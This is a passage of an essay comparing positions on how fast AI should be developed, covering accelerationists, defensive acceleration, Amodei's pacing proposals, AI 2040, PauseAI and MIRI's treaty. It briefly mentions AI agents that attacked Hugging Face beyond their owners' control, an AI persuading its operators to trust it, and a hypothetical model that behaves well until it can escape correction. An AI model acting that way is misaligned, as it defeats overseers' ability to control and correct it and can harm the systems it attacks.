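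He thinks people dismiss international restraint too quickly. Public opinion may change as AI affects more lives, and countries have made enormous efforts before when they felt threatened, as when the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people in the Second World War. A government that assumes its rival will cheat may also bring about the race it fears because, as in a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it expects the other to.

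Measures to slow AI could also do serious harm. A democracy that slowed down more than an authoritarian rival might give that rival lasting military dominance, and Carlsmith thinks some advocates of safety have been too unwilling to admit this. An authority able to find every secret AI project would need frightening powers of surveillance. It might use them against political opponents, or demand a permanent ban after the danger had passed. Enforcing an agreement could also start the war it was meant to prevent, if one country bombed another's data centre because it wrongly believed the other was cheating.

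For these reasons Carlsmith would not support a pause if its harms were too great, and he would not wait for proof of perfect safety. He also disagrees that researchers should give up on alignment and work only on a ban, since even a good agreement might last only a few years and somebody would have to use that time for alignment research. He suggests limiting the enforcers' power by dividing it among independent bodies, making their decisions public and giving the rules expiry dates. Governments would find it easier to agree on such limits before an emergency than during one, when frightened voters might accept almost any power that seemed likely to stop AI quickly.

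## Who argues for speed, who for restraint, and on what assumptions?

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to stop AI development but does not claim they should stop it now. Others would stop it today, and some think nobody should have the power to stop it. People who want the same pace often want it for quite different reasons.

### The case for speed

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in 2022 with online posts by Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, and a few anonymous allies. They start from a physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself to absorb and use more energy. They see life, markets and AI as stages of this process, and they want civilisation to use ever more energy and spread intelligence through space, whether or not that intelligence is human.

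The thermodynamics that effective accelerationists cite is a poor guide to what people should do. A forest fire also uses up energy quickly, and that is no reason to let it spread. Their practical argument is better. They say that evolution and markets, which nobody planned, find and discard mistakes that a central planner would miss, while an AI regulator could make one large mistake on everyone's behalf. They therefore oppose any restraint. The argument works only for mistakes that somebody survives to correct, so it assumes that AI won't cause one that kills everyone.

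Andreessen reaches the same policy from nearly the opposite view of AI. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World" describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and calls the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error. He thinks almost everything people value, from medicines to higher wages, comes from applying intelligence to problems, so in his view delaying AI would do harm in every field. Most of that harm would be invisible, because nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt system would have cured. His 2023 manifesto, published a few months after the essay, calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

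He wants companies to build AI as fast as they can, without rules that protect them from competition with start-ups or freely available models. He compares campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, some of whom were sincere, while others were bootleggers who profited from the ban. He suspects that large AI companies hope to profit from regulation in the same way.

Barnett makes a more careful case for speed. He expects alignment to be fairly easy and safety to come mainly through using AI. He would accept a short delay if it lowered the risk of extinction enough, so evidence about safety research could change his mind, whereas such research has little role in Andreessen's argument. Bostrom's timing result shows that someone who counts only people alive today can also favour haste while thinking AI very dangerous.

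A third group puts the national lead first. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best case for this view earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which takes the danger seriously. He argued that researchers can probably solve the control problem but could easily fail in a rush. A two-year lead over China would let the United States use some of that time for safety, while a lead of only a few months would leave no time for caution. He therefore wanted the government to protect AI laboratories from spies, help build data centres at home and eventually take charge of the project.

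On this view, moving fast now makes it possible to slow down later. The plan works only if the leader does slow down once it is ahead, and the leader will be most tempted to keep going when its systems are becoming most useful. Its speed may also push its rival to hurry. Each country can see the other's caution as a trick. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described even Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

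### Speeding up protection first

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means slowing technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speeding up those that lower it. People may be unable to prevent an invention forever, but they can often change which of two inventions comes first.

Suppose tools for designing new viruses will be ready in five years, but cheap air filters and very fast vaccines will take eight. People would be exposed for three years. Governments could close that gap without slowing science as a whole if they funded the protections well enough to have them in six years and delayed the design tools by one year.

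Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a programme around this idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying a technology usually does great harm. He makes an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses people, and he has put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%.

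Buterin wants more money for technologies that make attacks harder without anyone having to decide who the good people are. For example, clean indoor air protects everyone who breathes it, and secure software protects its users from both criminals and governments. His approach appeals to people who fear an AI race but also fear the authority that would be needed to stop it.

In January 2025 he added two measures in case defence develops too slowly. The first would make people who build, deploy or use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that is not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a weekly permit, which would cover all of the chips or none, so no government could switch off its rival's chips and keep its own running.

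Defence is weakest against loss of control, because filters can stop a virus but not an AI that persuades its operators to trust it. Some defensive tools also help attackers, since an AI that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for thieves.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as normal technology, would also strengthen society's defences, but for a different reason. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough for people to notice problems and respond. They recommend reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, better security where attackers would strike, and help for public bodies that want to use AI well. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few approved developers, because everyone would then depend on those developers.

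Their programme never stops development, so there is no pause to end. Much of it would be useful even if they are wrong about AI, but the part about approved developers would not. In an argument over this on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, one contributor wrote that if the 2040s bring only a few clever AI gadgets, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. A reader objected that people who see AI as normal technology want quite different preparations, and that if they are right, preparing for superintelligence could do real damage.

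### Pacing with conditions

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for less than its reputation suggests. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but set no speed, date or threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from someone outside the companies, and did not want a pause.

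IFP divides the case for building the option to pace AI development into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would bring serious risks, and building this option is a good response. It finds measurable support for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. It still recommends preparing, and lists 23 measures. Under its proposals, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get at least $84 million a year and work with industry on a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify. IFP also proposes stricter controls on chip exports to lengthen the American lead and give the government more time.

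The rule for slowing down would take effect only if companies crossed a preset threshold, and even then AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will let people who disagree about the future compromise, since someone who thinks AI will never reach a threshold loses little by accepting it. But IFP has not yet proposed any numbers, and the disagreement may return once someone does.

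Amodei goes further and wants slower progress now. He gives two reasons in his September essay: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if used well. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

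Companies would use the extra time to fix weaknesses in their operations, improve alignment, learn to see what happens inside models, and test them better. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would require evidence of particular safety properties before a developer could advance or deploy a model that had reached a certain level of capability. The restraint would therefore have no fixed end date and would apply to each such model until its developer had that evidence.

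On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would apply only to companies at the frontier. They would have to assess risks when they start training a model, and regulators could block training as well as release. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which Amodei said could grow.

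Critics say that a 90-day wait would use up much of a leading company's advantage. The loss would usually be smaller than that, because the company could go on using its older models. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a 90-day wait sets the company back by

90 × (1 − 1/s) days.

That is a delay of 21 days if research would be 1.3 times as fast, and 60 days if it would be three times as fast. The delay is short when self-improvement is weak and longer when it is strong, which is when Amodei wants the rule to matter. But the delay would recur with every such model, and Chinese companies would not have to wait.

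Amodei's allies differ on what they want. Altman agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would leave the most capable systems inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

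Others object to the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that the rules would favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous and unfriendly post, relays his criticism. Amodei's November outline would make the rules compulsory and let states go further than Congress, which partly answers Karpf but gives Le Pogam more to worry about.

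A third criticism comes from people who want more restraint. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. Such a pause would remove only the first of Amodei's reasons, so his answer would show whether he mainly fears China or mainly thinks a pause is unnecessary.

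### The case for a longer restraint

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its detailed plan for restraint. The plan is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes it as a pause of a couple of years, but Kokotajlo, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, speaks of roughly a decade of slower and more open development.

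The first of the plan's two main parts is openness about research. Companies would publish everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*. Each country could see what the other was working on, and several companies would advance slowly together. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as central to the plan, because governments would base their rules on what it revealed.

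The second part limits hardware. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the two countries cap the growth of their computing power and robots at fourfold a year. The United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and permits are so scarce that each costs about $200,000. The writer expects these caps to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has.

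The plan's strongest feature is how little it gives up. According to a footnote, the world economy would grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. If he is right, most of the benefits Andreessen wants would arrive during the slowdown. But the figure comes from the plan's own economic model, and nobody has seen an economy grow anywhere near that fast.

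*AI 2040 Plan A* would end its ten-year restraint when people can trust AI to take over the work of making AI safe. One of its authors wrote in a comment that by then people should mostly be handing over to AIs able to solve the remaining problems, including philosophical ones. The author also thinks it may be very difficult to make AI that good at philosophy, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. This is a serious gap because it concerns the plan's condition for ending the restraint.

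The plan also relies on politicians. In the failure scenarios it describes, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to the companies or a leader decides to race ahead anyway. A reader of the announcement said that the plan assumes American leaders will come to share the safety community's view of AI by 2028. He thinks that if they do, they may take over the AI companies rather than let private firms keep owning something so dangerous.

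PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would decide when to allow training again. The group's best argument is that the burden of proof should fall on developers, just as a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. PauseAI offers no estimate of how long the pause would last, and the condition of democratic control could keep it in force even after people knew how to build the systems safely.

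The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, proposes the strictest limits. A 2025 draft treaty by its researchers would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Any group of more than 16 leading AI chips would have to be in a monitored building. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, including research into methods that need less computation, because these would let people evade the limits on chips. People could keep using existing AI.

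Yudkowsky and Soares add that governments must be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the ban, if warnings and diplomacy fail. They set no end date and think the halt may have to last decades. They hope researchers will find ways to make people more intelligent, and that those people, rather than AI, will solve alignment.

All this follows from the beliefs that present methods would almost certainly lead to extinction and that humanity will get no second attempt. Anyone who holds both sees little value in a delay of a year or two. The proposal looks extreme mainly to people who reject one of these beliefs, so arguing about air strikes rarely changes anyone's mind about the treaty.

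### Where do the camps divide?

The table gives each position's assumptions. A dagger (†) marks an answer inferred from other claims by a position's holders because they have not clearly stated it.

| Position | Is there a control problem? | Solved in time? | Agentic AI? | Low plateau? | Cost of delay | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | None that justifies control from above | Competition will sort it out† | Yes, and welcome† | No† | Slows the growth of civilisation | Competition is good |
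| Andreessen | No | Nothing to solve† | No goals of its own | No† | Preventable deaths | China must not win |
| Barnett | Yes, but fairly easy | Yes, mainly through use | Yes | No† | Many deaths each year | Small part of his case† |
| National lead (Aschenbrenner) | Yes | Yes, if the lead is long enough | Yes | No | Loss of the lead | China will not stop |
| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, unless people choose tools | Cannot count on one† | High, except for the most dangerous AI | Fears a race and a single ruler |
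| Normal technology | Yes, but ordinary methods can handle it | Yes, as AI spreads slowly† | A tool people can control | Not needed | Lost benefits and weaker defences | Use matters more than invention† |
| Conditional pacing (Amodei) | Yes | Yes, with more time | Yes | No | High, so slow down without stopping | China must not overtake |
| Plan A | Yes | Not at the present pace | Yes† | No | Small, because growth continues | A verified deal with China |
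| PauseAI | Yes | Not at the present pace | Yes† | Cannot count on one† | Worth paying | A treaty |
| MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, extremely hard | Not with present methods | Yes | No | Tiny compared with extinction | A treaty backed by force |

Few of these positions depend on AI progress stalling at a low level of capability. LeCun and Marcus doubt present methods, but the people with the most developed programmes for speed want it because they expect AI to become very powerful. The camps differ much more in the table's columns on control and time. Even there, in half the positions, control is a real problem with some hope of a solution, and these positions differ mostly on how long the solution will take.

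To see which disagreements are factual, suppose everyone learned that a one-year worldwide delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Barnett says he would accept that delay, so his opposition is mainly factual. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their view of AI before they could accept the 20% figure, so their disagreement is factual too. Aschenbrenner's argument would depend on whether China could cheat, which is partly a question about inspections and partly one of trust.

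Andreessen might still refuse a one-year pause, because he expects companies to capture the regulator and officials to keep their powers after the year ends. Buterin shares some of that distrust, and his weekly permits are meant to keep anyone from abusing a pause. Karpf distrusts the companies more than the government. Expiry dates, published decisions and independent inspectors might settle these disagreements, though a better estimate of the risk would not.

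Followers of e/acc could refuse for a third reason, which concerns values. If a future run by AI is as good as one run by people, losing control matters much less. Barnett holds a milder version of this view. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a future to contain almost nothing of value, so they would consider losing control the worst event in history. People also disagree about whether people not yet born count, and whether it is right to risk the lives of people who would object. No experiment can answer these questions, though one could show that the risk is smaller than somebody thought.

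People who favor the same pace can have incompatible reasons. Among the advocates of speed, Verdon welcomes AI as a possible successor to humanity, while Andreessen says that it is a tool and will never want anything. If Verdon is right about where AI is heading, Andreessen's reassurance is false. The advocates of restraint are also divided. The AI Futures Project would eventually hand control to AI, MIRI would wait for smarter humans, and PauseAI would keep voters in charge. All three could sign a treaty in 2027 and later disagree sharply about when to end it.

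Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a bipartisan coalition behind the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, with members ranging from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Such a coalition may be much better at stopping something than at agreeing on what should replace it.

A person's estimate of the risk from AI is a poor guide to the pace they want. Hinton and Musk have both put the chance of AI destroying humanity at roughly 10% to 20%, yet Hinton signed the call for a prohibition, while Musk runs a company that builds frontier models. They differ over whether staying out of the race would make anyone safer, and perhaps over how much the benefits are worth.

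### What should change their minds?

Each position has at least one weak point that evidence could test. Some of the findings below already exist, and others would need research that nobody has done.

- e/acc: strong evidence that AI systems have no experiences. Verdon wants to spread consciousness as well as intelligence, and a galaxy of unconscious machines would do only half of that.
- Andreessen: the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the agents wanted anything in the human sense, the people who owned them were not controlling them.
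- Barnett: a model that behaved well through years of ordinary use and then badly at its first real chance to escape correction. Use would have made it look safer without making it safe.
- National lead: a demonstration that inspectors could find a secret Chinese project within a few months. In Gan's example, even imperfect monitoring makes cheating a bad bet.
- Defensive acceleration: proof that in some field, such as engineered disease, attackers keep the advantage however much governments spend on defence. Speeding up protection would not be enough there.
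- Normal technology: large organisations handing important decisions to AI within months of its release, with nobody checking them. Slow adoption is what gives people time to respond in Narayanan and Kapoor's account.
- Conditional pacing: an independent finding that models delayed for safety work turned out no safer than models released on schedule. It would suggest that companies cannot make good use of extra weeks, and that Amodei should want either a much longer delay or none.
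- Plan A: a small group matching the leading models with a hundredth of their computing power. Caps on hardware would no longer hold back a secret project, and open research might even help it.
- PauseAI: evidence that safety researchers learn mostly from each new generation of models and quickly run out of things to learn from old ones. A pause until AI is safe could then last forever.
- MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares: a method that correctly predicted the hidden faults of several new generations before anyone tested them, including one that was far more capable than the last. Researchers would then have some reason to trust it on a system they could not afford to get wrong.

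Few people have said in advance what would change their minds. Amodei has come closest among the heads of AI companies by promising to stop if safe development proves impossible, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him that it is. IFP likewise has not specified the thresholds at which the government should act. Until someone does, supporters of conditional pacing can agree on the policy while expecting it to take effect next year, in ten years or never.
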